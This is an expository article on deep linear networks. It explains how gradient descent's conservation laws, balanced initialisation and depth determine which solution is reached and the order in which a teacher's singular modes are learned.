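# Implicit bias of gradient descent in deep linear networks: how depth, input covariance and the teacher map determine the solution reached

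## What is a deep linear network, and in what sense does training choose a solution?

A deep linear network is a neural network with no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between one layer and the next. The network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of adjustable numbers (its first layer of weights), multiplies the result by a second matrix, and continues through N layers. A product of matrices is again a matrix, so the whole network computes a single linear map, Wx, with

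W = W_N W_{N−1} ⋯ W_1.

W is the end-to-end matrix and N is the depth. The vectors between the layers are the hidden layers, and the width of each is its number of coordinates. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, W can be any matrix of the right shape. Most of the theory assumes such widths, because a narrower hidden layer would limit the maps the network can compute.

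Ordinary linear regression, with its single weight matrix, can represent every map that a deep linear network can. Depth matters because training adjusts the factors W_1 to W_N instead of W itself, which changes the path of training and sometimes the solution it reaches. Researchers study this simple model because it can be analysed exactly but shares several difficult features with practical networks, including a non-convex loss and more weights than the task needs, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) point out in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts it first among the field's solvable settings and compares its role to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics. Each result still needs to be checked separately in nonlinear networks.

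### The training problem

In the usual set-up, a fixed matrix M, called the teacher, generates the targets y = Mx, sometimes with added noise. The inputs x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ = E[xx^T], where E denotes an average over the data. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the input coordinates, and the other entries are the covariances between them. Whitened inputs have Σ equal to the identity, so they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.

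Training tries to reduce the squared-error loss, which for a noise-free teacher depends on W only through its difference from M:

L = ½E‖y − Wx‖² = ½ tr[(W − M) Σ (W − M)^T].

An error in W along an input direction with variance 4 therefore adds four times as much to the loss as the same error along a direction with variance 1. Independent noise adds only a constant to the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. On a finite sample, noise also moves the best-fitting map away from M, to the ordinary least-squares solution E[yx^T]Σ^{-1}.

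Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves each layer a small step against its gradient, W_j ← W_j − η ∂L/∂W_j, where η is the step size. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_j = (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})^T (W − M) Σ (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)^T.

The middle factor, (W − M)Σ, is the gradient of one-layer regression. The factors around it come from the other layers, so the update to each layer depends on the current size and orientation of all the others, which makes training nonlinear even though the network is linear.

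Most theorems concern gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which dW_j/dt = −∂L/∂W_j. This differential equation is often easier to analyse than gradient descent with finite steps. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, note that many results for gradient flow carry over to finite steps, either by a parallel step-by-step argument or by bounding the distance between the paths of gradient flow and gradient descent.

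### Singular values in a 2×2 example

The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is the same direction stretched by 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs. M therefore turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, which are the singular values of M.

Every matrix has a description of this kind, called its singular value decomposition, M = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ⋯. Each v is an input direction (a right singular vector), each u is an output direction (a left singular vector), and the s are the singular values, in decreasing order. Here u and v are the same because M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, but in general they differ. A singular value together with its two vectors is called a mode. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The sum of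 the squared singular values equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries (here 9 + 1 = 10), and the sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm (here 3 + 1 = 4).

Modes let researchers follow training one number at a time. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) track u^T W v for each mode of the teacher. This quantity is close to zero when the network's weights are tiny and equals s once the network has fully learned the mode.

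### Two kinds of choice

The layer matrices at the end of training determine both the end-to-end matrix W and how W is factored across the layers. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer computes w_2 w_1 x. If the teacher is the number 3, the weights (3, 1), (1, 3) and (300, 0.01) all fit it perfectly, computing the same function with different layers.

The same freedom exists for matrices. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, observed that for any invertible matrix C, the pair W_2 C and C^{-1} W_1 has the same product as W_2 and W_1, so only the overall map can be unique. A three-layer network of 2×2 matrices has 12 weights, and fixing an invertible product W removes four degrees of freedom, which leaves an eight-dimensional set of weights for the same function. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*,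 count the dimensions that remain when the weights are also balanced. Balanced weights have equal singular values in neighbouring layers, and gradient flow preserves balance. For N square layers of width d with an invertible product, (N − 1)d(d − 1)/2 dimensions remain. In this example that is two, one rotation angle for each hidden layer.

How W is divided among the layers affects how W changes during training. Suppose a two-layer network with one weight per layer computes x, the teacher is 3, and the input has variance 1. Under gradient flow, the product w_2 w_1 changes at the rate (w_1² + w_2²)(3 − w_2 w_1). This rate is 4 with weights (1, 1) and about 200 with weights (10, 0.1). In larger networks, layer matrices with the same product can change W in different directions as well as at different speeds.

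Training "chooses" a solution only in the sense that the starting weights and the update rule determine the end point when the data do not. This effect is called implicit bias, a tendency to reach some global minima and not others although the loss contains no penalty that separates them. In the simplest case, one-layer regression, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

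### Three data situations

How much room the data leave depends on which inputs occur and which outputs the training set contains.

In situation (a), the inputs span the whole input space and the training set contains every output. Σ is then invertible, so a perfect fit, (W − M)Σ = 0, requires W = M. Two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to determine the 2×2 teacher above. Every training run that reaches a perfect fit therefore ends with the same W, but runs can still differ in their layer matrices, the order in which they learn, and the result of stopping early.

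Situation (b) keeps every output, but its inputs span only part of the space, as happens whenever there are fewer training examples than input coordinates. Suppose the only training input is (1, 1), with target (3, 3). Then W fits if and only if each of its rows sums to 3, which leaves two of its four entries free. The minimum-norm solution, the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries, has 1.5 in every position. It reproduces the teacher's mode of size 3 and drops the mode of size 1, which the training data do not determine. It also has the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm of all the fits.

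In situation (c), the training set contains only some of the outputs, or only certain combinations of the entries of M. Matrix completion is the standard example: some entries of M are known and the task is to fill in the rest. If the bottom-right entry of the 2×2 teacher is missing, any value fits, and the natural notions of a "simple" answer no longer agree:

| Missing entry | Rank | Sum of squared entries | Nuclear norm |
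|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| ½ | 1 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (the teacher) | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Filling in 0 minimises the sum of squares, whereas filling in ½ minimises both the rank and the nuclear norm. Neither value recovers this teacher, which has rank 2. A preference for low rank helps only when the teacher has low rank.

All three situations are cases of matrix sensing. A sensing problem consists of measurement matrices A_1, …, A_m and readings b_i = ⟨M, A_i⟩, where ⟨M, A⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. In matrix completion, each A_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For regression, Cohen and Razin show that Wx = y is equivalent to one measurement per output, with measurement matrices e_1 x^T, e_2 x^T and so on, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The input (1, 1) above gives two measurement matrices, one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), the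 other with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both readings are 3.

Regression is therefore the special case of matrix sensing in which the data include every output for each input. Every row of W is then fitted to the same inputs, so an input direction missing for one output is missing for all of them. In matrix completion, the missing entries can differ from row to row, so a preference for low rank can help determine one row's missing entries from those observed in other rows.

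### What the loss surface settles

Replacing W by a product of layers makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can get trapped in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but higher than its best value. Cohen and Razin prove non-convexity by showing that every gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. If the loss were convex, that point would be a global minimum, but the zero map is the best fit only in degenerate cases.

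Baldi and Hornik showed that the traps do not exist with one hidden layer if Σ is invertible and the matrix E[yx^T]Σ^{-1}E[xy^T] has distinct positive eigenvalues. The loss then has one minimum, up to the freedom of inserting C between the layers, and every other critical point (a point where all gradients vanish) is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions. With whitened inputs and a noise-free teacher, W at each critical point contains some of the teacher's modes in full and none of the others, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the missing singular values. The 2×2 teacher gives four loss levels: 5 for the zero map, 4.5 with only the small mode, 0.5 with only the large one, and 0 for M itself.

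Baldi and Hornik conjectured that deeper linear networks also lack poor local minima, and Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and widths. The theorem assumes that Σ and E[xy^T] have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the same eigenvalues are distinct. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, assumed only that the matrices of training inputs and training targets have full row rank.

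These conditions on the inputs hold in situation (a) but not in (b), and the squared error over complete outputs does not cover situation (c). Laurent and von Brecht (2017) proved in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* that, if the thinnest layer is the input or the output, every local minimum is global for any loss that is a convex, differentiable function of W, such as the loss in matrix completion. Their result requires no assumption about the data.

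With square layers, training could stall short of a perfect fit only at a critical point where W is singular. If W is invertible, so is every layer, and the gradient above can vanish only when (W − M)Σ = 0, which means a perfect fit. More generally, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that when the inputs and targets have full row rank, a critical point with a full-rank W is a global minimum and one with a singular W is a saddle.

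With poor local minima ruled out, the open question is which global minimum training reaches. The loss doesn't determine this, because it is the same at every global minimum. In situation (a) the global minima share W but differ in their layers, and in situations (b) and (c) they also differ in W.

Training can also be slow. Near zero weights, the loss of a two-layer network with one weight per layer is roughly ½s² − s w_1 w_2, which curves downward along w_1 = w_2. With three layers the corresponding term is s w_1 w_2 w_3, and the curvature at zero vanishes. For s = 3 and weights of 0.01, the gradient on each weight is about 0.03 with two layers and 0.0003 with three. Kawaguchi proved that saddles with no direction of negative curvature exist whenever there are two or more hidden layers, and never with one. Wendin and Altafini report that gradient flow always converges to some critical point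 and almost surely avoids saddles that have such a direction, but that saddles without one can slow it so much that a practitioner stops the run too soon. If the run stops near one of these saddles, W lacks some of the teacher's modes, even when the data allow only one perfect fit.

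## What does gradient descent conserve, and what law does the whole network obey?

The way W is split among the layers affects training. Gradient flow limits how this split can change because, for each pair of neighbouring layers, it keeps one matrix built from their weights at its initial value. If all these matrices start at zero, W follows a differential equation that does not contain the individual layers' weights.

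### The conservation law

Let ℓ(W) be the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix and ∇ℓ(W) its gradient, which is (W − M)Σ for squared error. Gradient flow moves layer j according to

dW_j/dt = −(W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})^T ∇ℓ(W) (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)^T.

The proof that Cohen and Razin give needs only a little algebra. Multiply the equation for layer j + 1 on the left by W_{j+1}^T, and the equation for layer j on the right by W_j^T. Both right-hand sides become −(W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})^T ∇ℓ(W) (W_j ⋯ W_1)^T, so

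W_{j+1}^T (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_j^T.

Now add to each side its own transpose. By the product rule, the left side becomes the time derivative of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} and the right side that of W_j W_j^T. Two quantities with equal derivatives keep a constant difference:

W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T = constant, for j = 1, …, N − 1.

The data enter only through ∇ℓ(W), which is the same on both sides, so the law holds for every teacher, every input covariance and every differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through W. Its diagonal entries show that, for each hidden unit, the sum of squares of the outgoing weights minus the sum of squares of the incoming weights never changes.

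The law arises because a matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing their product. Replacing W_{j+1} by W_{j+1}(I + εS) and W_j by (I − εS)W_j, for small ε, leaves W unchanged to first order. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and the gradient has no component along it. When S is symmetric, this is also the direction in which ½ tr[S(W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T)] grows fastest, so a path that is always perpendicular to it keeps this quantity constant. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) defines conservation laws by this perpendicularity, so they depend only on the architecture.

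A hidden layer of width d contributes d(d + 1)/2 conserved quantities, which explains Menon and Yu's count of the dimensions that remain free when the weights are balanced.

Gradient descent with a finite step η obeys the law only approximately, because the terms of order η cancel as above but each step leaves a change of order η².

### Balanced weights

Weights are balanced when all these constants are zero, so that W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^T. The two sides have the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so neighbouring layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the right singular vectors of layer j + 1 are the left singular vectors of layer j. These vectors cancel when the layers are multiplied, and each singular value of W is the Nth power of a singular value that all the layers share. For example, a balanced three-layer network that has learned the 2×2 teacher, with singular values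 3 and 1, has singular values 1.44 and 1 in every layer. Only the rotations between the layers still depend on the initial weights.

Small random weights are nearly balanced. If the entries have size α, the conserved matrices have entries of order α², and they stay that small while the weights grow. In a two-layer network that starts with weights around 0.01, the imbalance is of order 0.0001, while W_1 W_1^T reaches an eigenvalue of about 3 once the network has learned a mode of size 3. Cohen and Razin justify assuming exact balance on the grounds that the imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights as training leaves the origin. The assumption doesn't limit which linear maps the network can represent, because every linear map has a balanced factorisation. Setting every layer to the identity matrix, a common initialisation, gives exact balance.

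### Two weights and one product

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, a and b, a teacher equal to 1 and an input of variance 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and gradient flow gives da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab). These equations conserve λ = a² − b². Every perfect fit satisfies ab = 1, so the only perfect fits a given start can reach are the points where the curve a² − b² = λ crosses the curve ab = 1.

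| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.09) | 0.0019 | (1.00, 1.00) |

Starting from (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 0) leads to the same function but different weights, and the conserved quantity a² − b² alone accounts for the difference. For the second start it equals 4, which together with ab = 1 gives a² = 2 + √5. The difference in weights affects how stable the end point is under finite steps.

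The value of λ also sets the pace. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the product z = ab obeys

dz/dt = √(λ² + 4z²) (1 − z),

an equation that Marcotte and colleagues use as their simplest case. The weights have dropped out, leaving z and a constant fixed at the start. With λ = 0 the factor in front of (1 − z) is 2|z|, which grows from 0.02 at the first start to 2 at the end. With λ = 4 it only rises from 4 to 4.47, so training is almost the same as one-layer regression with a step four times as large.

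When the weights start at (0.1, −0.1), their product z is −0.01 and should rise to 1, but the factor 2|z| vanishes at zero, so z approaches zero and never crosses it. A slight imbalance is enough to avoid this. From (0.1, −0.09), the corresponding factor never falls below 0.0019, so z passes zero and goes on to 1.

### The equation for the end-to-end matrix

The same elimination of the layers works for matrices. The product rule, applied to W = W_N ⋯ W_1, gives one term per layer:

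dW/dt = −Σ_j (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})(W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})^T ∇ℓ(W) (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)^T(W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1).

As it stands, this depends on how the layers split W. Now suppose the weights are balanced. Every layer then has the form W_j = U_j D U_{j−1}^T, with one diagonal matrix D for all layers and orthogonal matrices U_j that match from layer to layer (taking square layers for simplicity). The inner factors cancel, so W_N ⋯ W_{j+1} = U_N D^{N−j} U_j^T, and this matrix times its transpose is U_N D^{2(N−j)} U_N^T. Since WW^T = U_N D^{2N} U_N^T, the result is WW^T raised to the power (N − j)/N. The layers on the right-hand side simplify in the same way, and

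dW/dt = −Σ_{j=1}^{N} (WW^T)^{(N−j)/N} ∇ℓ(W) (W^T W)^{(j−1)/N}.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) derived this end-to-end equation in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*. A fractional power of WW^T has the same eigenvectors as WW^T, with each eigenvalue raised to that power. For N = 1 the equation is ordinary gradient flow on W. For N = 2 it is dW/dt = −(WW^T)^{1/2} ∇ℓ(W) − ∇ℓ(W)(W^T W)^{1/2}.

The equation depends on depth but not on the hidden widths, so for balanced weights width does not matter unless a layer is narrow enough to limit the rank. Arora and colleagues checked this in 2018 on a regression task with 2,565 examples, 128 input features and one output. They trained networks of depth 2 and 3 from small weights, and also trained a one-layer model with updates taken from the equation. The loss curves agreed closely, and networks with hidden layers of width 1 and 100 trained at about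 the same speed.

Depth therefore acts as a preconditioner, a rule that rescales the gradient before the step. It splits the gradient into components u_r v_q^T and multiplies each by Σ_j σ_r^{2(N−j)/N} σ_q^{2(j−1)/N}, where u_r and v_q are left and right singular vectors of the current W, and σ_r and σ_q are the corresponding singular values. If W has singular values 3 and 1, two layers multiply the component along the large mode by 6, the one along the small mode by 2, and each of the two mixed components by 4. With three layers, the factors are 13, 3 and 7.4.

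When the network has a single output, W is a row vector w and the equation simplifies. Depth multiplies the whole gradient by ‖w‖^{2−2/N}, and the part of it along w by a further factor of N. If w starts small, it is roughly the sum of its past updates, so Arora and colleagues compare the effect to momentum combined with an adaptive step size. With the best step size for each depth, the deeper networks were slightly slower on squared error but considerably faster on a fourth-power loss.

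For N ≥ 3 and a single output, this preconditioning cannot be written as a penalty added to the loss, so the bias of depth lies in the path that gradient descent takes. Arora and colleagues proved that no function of w has the preconditioned gradient as its gradient, as long as the original gradient is continuous near w = 0 and nonzero there. A true gradient integrates to zero around any closed loop, and the proof finds a loop where the preconditioned gradient does not. Near the origin the original gradient is almost constant. The loop runs straight along its direction between distances r and R from the origin, on both sides, and joins the ends with two semicircles. The integral is approximately 2(R^p − r^p)(N/p − 1) times the size of the original gradient, with p = 3 − 2/N. This expression vanishes only when N = p, that is, for N = 1 and N = 2. At N = 2 the preconditioned gradient can be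 a true gradient, for example when the loss is linear.

### How depth changes the speed of each singular value

The end-to-end equation gives a law for each singular value. Because u_r and v_r keep unit length, their own motion does not contribute to the change of σ_r = u_r^T W v_r to first order, so dσ_r/dt = u_r^T (dW/dt) v_r. Each of the N terms of the sum then contributes the same power, σ_r^{2(N−j)/N} σ_r^{2(j−1)/N} = σ_r^{2−2/N}, and

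dσ_r/dt = −N σ_r^{2−2/N} u_r^T ∇ℓ(W) v_r.

This is the singular-value law of Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. The last factor is how strongly the loss pulls on the mode, and for a given W it does not depend on depth. Depth enters only through the multiplier N σ_r^{2−2/N}:

| Singular value σ | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
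| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 21 |

In a one-layer model, all singular values change at the same rate under the same gradient. With two layers, a singular value of 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of 0.01, with three layers 464 times as fast, and with four layers 1,000 times as fast. A singular value therefore grows faster as it gets larger, while one near zero hardly moves, and each added layer widens the gap. The factor N in front is the same for all modes, so it changes only the overall speed.

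In the 2019 matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, singular values behaved accordingly. They stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, with a sharper switch at depth 3 than at depth 2. Very deep networks can stall when they start from small weights. In the 2018 regression experiments, a network of depth 4 needed about 65,000 iterations before its loss visibly fell, and one of depth 8 had made no visible progress after 100,000. Both improved immediately when every layer started at the identity.

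The singular vectors of W also move. Arora and colleagues proved that, if the singular values start distinct and nonzero, these vectors can stop moving only when they diagonalise ∇ℓ(W), meaning they line up with the gradient's singular vectors. Once they line up, each mode evolves as a separate scalar problem, so we can solve for the order in which the network learns the teacher's modes.

At σ_r = 0 the multiplier is zero for every N ≥ 2. If W is zero and the weights are balanced, every layer is zero and gradient descent never moves them. More generally, Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning deep linear neural networks* that when Σ is invertible and the start is balanced, the rank of W stays constant at all finite times. In the infinite-time limit, the rank can drop but not rise. So a balanced start of rank 1 can at best reach the rank-1 matrix that holds only the larger mode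 of the 2×2 teacher. That leaves a loss of 0.5, even though the data determine the whole teacher.

Because the rank of W is constant, a square W that starts invertible stays invertible, so its determinant never reaches zero and keeps its sign. A balanced start with a negative determinant therefore cannot reach the 2×2 teacher, whose determinant is 3, and training converges to a singular W instead. The start (0.1, −0.1) is a one-dimensional example. Starting every layer at the identity gives W a determinant of 1, so training cannot reach any teacher with a negative determinant.

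### Steepest descent with a different ruler

The loop argument rules out a hidden penalty only when the distance between matrices is the usual one, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Bah and colleagues define a different Riemannian metric, a rule that assigns lengths to small changes of W and may vary from one W to another, on the set of matrices of a fixed rank. They showed that for balanced weights and invertible Σ, the end-to-end equation is gradient flow, or steepest descent, on the original loss in this metric, and that W is the only solution that stays in that set.

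Depth changes the metric but not the loss. For a single singular value, the distance from 0 to σ is √N σ^{1/N}, which is how far N equal weights travel when their product grows from 0 to σ. The same change in σ therefore covers more distance when σ is small. With three layers, a change from 0.01 to 0.02 is about 17 times as long as a change from 1 to 1.01. Steepest descent follows the direction that reduces the loss most per unit of distance, so it moves large singular values first.

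### When the weights are not balanced

The conservation law holds for any initialization, but the laws that assume balanced weights can fail when the weights start unbalanced. For example, the singular-value law fails at the start (2, 0). The product of the weights is zero there, so the law gives a rate of change of zero, but the true rate is 4. Bah and colleagues use a similar example, with weights 0 and 1, to show that the rank of W can change in finite time when the weights are unbalanced.

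More seriously, W may no longer determine its own velocity. In a two-layer network of invertible 2×2 matrices, fixing both W and the conserved matrix still leaves a one-dimensional family of weights. If the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity, the members of this family differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer. With W fixed, the velocity depends on the weights only through W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1, which the rotation does not change. For any other conserved matrix, members of the family can give W different velocities.

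Marcotte and colleagues turned this observation into theorems. They call weights relaxed balanced when each conserved matrix is λ_j I for some number λ_j. For two layers with an invertible W, such weights give the closed equation

dW/dt = −½[(λ²I + 4WW^T)^{1/2} + λI] ∇ℓ(W) − ½ ∇ℓ(W)[(λ²I + 4W^T W)^{1/2} − λI],

which is the matrix version of the equation for z above. Deeper networks with square layers also have a closed equation under this condition, with one constant per hidden layer. In the other direction, if a two-layer network has full-rank layers and its hidden layer is no wider than the larger of input and output, no other start gives a closed equation that works for every loss. Their notion of "every loss" includes losses assembled from smooth pieces, which makes the negative result somewhat easier to obtain.

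Wider hidden layers, the usual case in practice, remained an open problem until October 2026, when *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) classified them for two layers of full rank, considering only smooth losses. With n outputs and m inputs, a closed equation exists in only two cases. In the first, the weights use only max(n, m) hidden directions, and the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity on those directions. In the second, the weights use n + m directions, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the conserved matrix are one positive number, repeated n times, and one negative number, repeated m times. With probability one, weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy neither condition, unless the network has a single input and a single output.

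Taken literally, this means the end-to-end equation almost never holds exactly for a randomly initialised wide network. But the result concerns only exact equations that hold for all losses at once, so the end-to-end equation can still be a good approximation. For small random weights the conserved matrices are of order α², which is why the equation tracked the 2018 training runs so well. For large unbalanced weights it can be badly wrong, and the initial size and shape of the weights then separately influence the solution.

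### Infinitely many layers

As N grows, the exponent 2 − 2/N in the singular-value law rises from 1 at two layers to 1.5 at four and 1.8 at ten, but stays below 2, so most of the change comes with the first few layers. An infinite-depth limit exists if each layer is the identity plus a correction of order 1/N, which keeps the product from vanishing or exploding. The layers then become a continuous family of matrices a(x), with x running from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

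Marcotte and colleagues proved that this continuous model has its own conservation law and, for balanced starts, the closed equation

dW/dt = −∫_0^1 (WW^T)^{1−x} ∇ℓ(W) (W^T W)^x dx.

In the infinite-depth limit, an integral replaces the sum over layers, and the singular-value law becomes dσ_r/dt = −σ_r² u_r^T ∇ℓ(W) v_r once time is rescaled to absorb the factor N. The conserved quantity at each x is d(a + a^T)/dx − (aa^T − a^T a). This is the limit of N²(W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T), where the factor N² is needed because the difference between the two products shrinks to zero as the layers approach the identity.

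Pfaff and Uhlenbeck (2026), in *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network*, use geometry to derive the same expression for complex matrices. They identify it, up to a constant, with the curvature in a one-dimensional version of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for the forces between elementary particles. They present the step from finite networks to this limit as a plausible calculation and leave a rigorous proof to later work. The calculation also implies that a penalty on the sum of squared weights has no infinite-depth limit, because every near-identity layer adds about d to the sum, whereas a penalty on the squared size of the rescaled conserved quantity stays finite.

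## In what order is the teacher learned, and how does depth sharpen that order?

The singular-value law gives the speed of each singular value of W, but the loss gradient along a mode usually also depends on the rest of W. That dependence disappears when the inputs are whitened, the training set contains every output, and the singular vectors of W already match the teacher's, so each teacher mode follows its own equation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived and solved these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. In their solutions, stronger modes are learned first, and extra layers sharpen this order.

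### One equation per mode

Take a teacher mode with singular value s and singular vectors u and v, and let w = u^T W v be the amount of it that the network has learned. With Σ = I the gradient is W − M, so the loss pulls on the mode with strength u^T(M − W)v = s − w. The singular-value law becomes

dw/dt = N w^{2−2/N} (s − w).

The same equation describes N layers that each hold one weight, all equal to a. Their product is w = a^N. Gradient flow on ½(s − a^N)² changes each weight at the rate da/dt = a^{N−1}(s − a^N), and the chain rule then gives the equation for w.

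At depth 2, Saxe and colleagues showed when the modes evolve separately. They described each mode i by two vectors with one entry per hidden unit: p_i holds the weights from the input direction v_i into the hidden layer, and q_i holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output direction u_i. In these terms the loss is

½ Σ_i (s_i − p_i·q_i)² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} (p_i·q_j)².

The terms (s_i − p_i·q_i)² make the two vectors of a mode grow and turn towards each other. The terms (p_i·q_j)² push the vectors of different modes apart until they are perpendicular. If the vectors of different modes start perpendicular, these cross terms stay zero and no mode affects another.

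Random weights do not meet this condition, but small ones come close. Saxe and colleagues trained a two-layer network from small random weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns, each with 1,000 output features. The simulated modes followed the predicted curves closely, though interaction between modes delayed them somewhat.

The assumption about the inputs is harder to relax. In *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks*, Bernstein and Uhler (2020) proved that when gradient descent with finite steps trains a network of three or more square layers, the layers can stay aligned throughout training only if some set of right singular vectors of the input-output correlation also diagonalises the input covariance. Whitened inputs always satisfy this condition, because their covariance is the identity, which every set of perpendicular directions diagonalises. Correlated inputs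 generally do not, and they mix the modes.

### The logistic curve at depth 2

In one-layer regression on whitened inputs, each mode follows dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, w(t) = s(1 − e^{−t}), so every mode reaches half its final size at t ≈ 0.69 regardless of s, and no mode is learned before another.

With two layers, the equation is dw/dt = 2w(s − w). The ratio w/(s − w) then grows exponentially at the rate 2s, which gives

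w(t) = s / [1 + (s/w(0) − 1) e^{−2st}].

This is a logistic curve. The mode grows like w(0)e^{2st} while it is small, rises steeply around half its final size, and levels off at s. It reaches half its final size at t = ln(s/w(0) − 1)/(2s), which is roughly log(1/w(0))/(2s) when w(0) is tiny. A mode twice as strong therefore reaches that point in about half the time. The starting value has a much weaker effect, since squaring it, for example from 10^-4 to 10^-8, only doubles the time.

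### A worked example at four depths

Suppose the teacher has a strong mode of size 2 and a weak mode of size 1, and both start at w(0) = 10^-4. Solving the mode equation gives these times and sizes:

| Depth N | Strong mode reaches half its size at t = | Size of the weak mode at that time | Weak mode reaches half its size at t = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 4.6 |
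| 3 | 10.4 | 0.0007 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 0.0004 | 49.7 |

When the strong mode is 90% complete, the weak mode has reached 0.04 at depth 2, but only 0.0008 at depth 3 and 0.0004 at depth 4.

The weak mode takes about twice as long as the strong one at every depth from 2 upwards. Greater depth makes a mode rise more abruptly after its wait. At depth 2, the strong mode takes 1.1 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its size, after a wait of about 2.5 units. At depth 4, the same rise takes 0.64 units, after a wait of about 25.

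The early phase explains the difference. While w is much smaller than s, the weight a in each layer follows da/dt = s a^{N−1}. At depth 2 this is exponential growth. For N above 2 the solution is

a(t)^{−(N−2)} = a(0)^{−(N−2)} − (N − 2) s t,

so the growth is faster than exponential, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite time t = a(0)^{−(N−2)} / [(N − 2)s]. The actual mode levels off at s instead, but this is close to the time at which it takes off. Call the strong mode s_1 and the weak one s_2. When the strong mode takes off, the right-hand side for the weak mode has lost only a fraction s_2/s_1 of its starting value. Since w = a^N, the weak mode has by then grown by the factor

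(1 − s_2/s_1)^{−N/(N−2)}.

For modes of size 2 and 1, by the time the strong mode takes off, the weak one has grown by a factor of 8 at depth 3, 4 at depth 4, and close to 2 in very deep networks. At these depths the factor does not depend on the starting value. At depth 2 it is (s_1/w(0))^{s_2/s_1}, which is 141 for w(0) = 10^-4 and grows as the start gets smaller. If both modes start at 10^-6, the weak mode has reached about 0.0014 at depth 2 when the strong one takes off, and about 0.000008 at depth 3.

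Depth makes more difference when modes are similar in size. With modes of 2 and 1.8, again starting at 10^-4, a depth-2 network has learned 29% of the weaker mode by the time it has learned half of the stronger one. That share falls to 2.5% at depth 3 and 0.5% at depth 4.

Depth also makes the order more sensitive to unequal starting values. At depth 3, a mode of size s that starts at a(0) takes off at time 1/(s a(0)^{1/3}), so a small start can outweigh the advantage of a large s. If the mode of size 2 starts at 10^-5 and the mode of size 1 starts at 10^-4, the weaker mode rises first, at about t = 21, and the stronger mode follows at about t = 23. At depth 2, the stronger mode rises well ahead of the weaker one from the same starting values. This reversal at depth 3 relies on an exactly aligned start, in which each mode has its own direction in the hidden layers.

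### How small do the initial weights need to be?

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, asked how small the starting value must be before two modes learn in separate stages. They call learning incremental if, at some time, the stronger mode has passed a large fraction f of its final size while the weaker mode is still below a small fraction g. Both modes start at the same value, f lies between ¾ and 1, and g lies between 0 and ¼. With r = s_1/s_2, they proved that the largest starting value that allows this is at most

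g s_2 (g/(rf))^{(1−g)/(r−1)} at depth 2, and g s_2 ((r − 1)/(r − g))^{N/(N−2)} for N ≥ 3.

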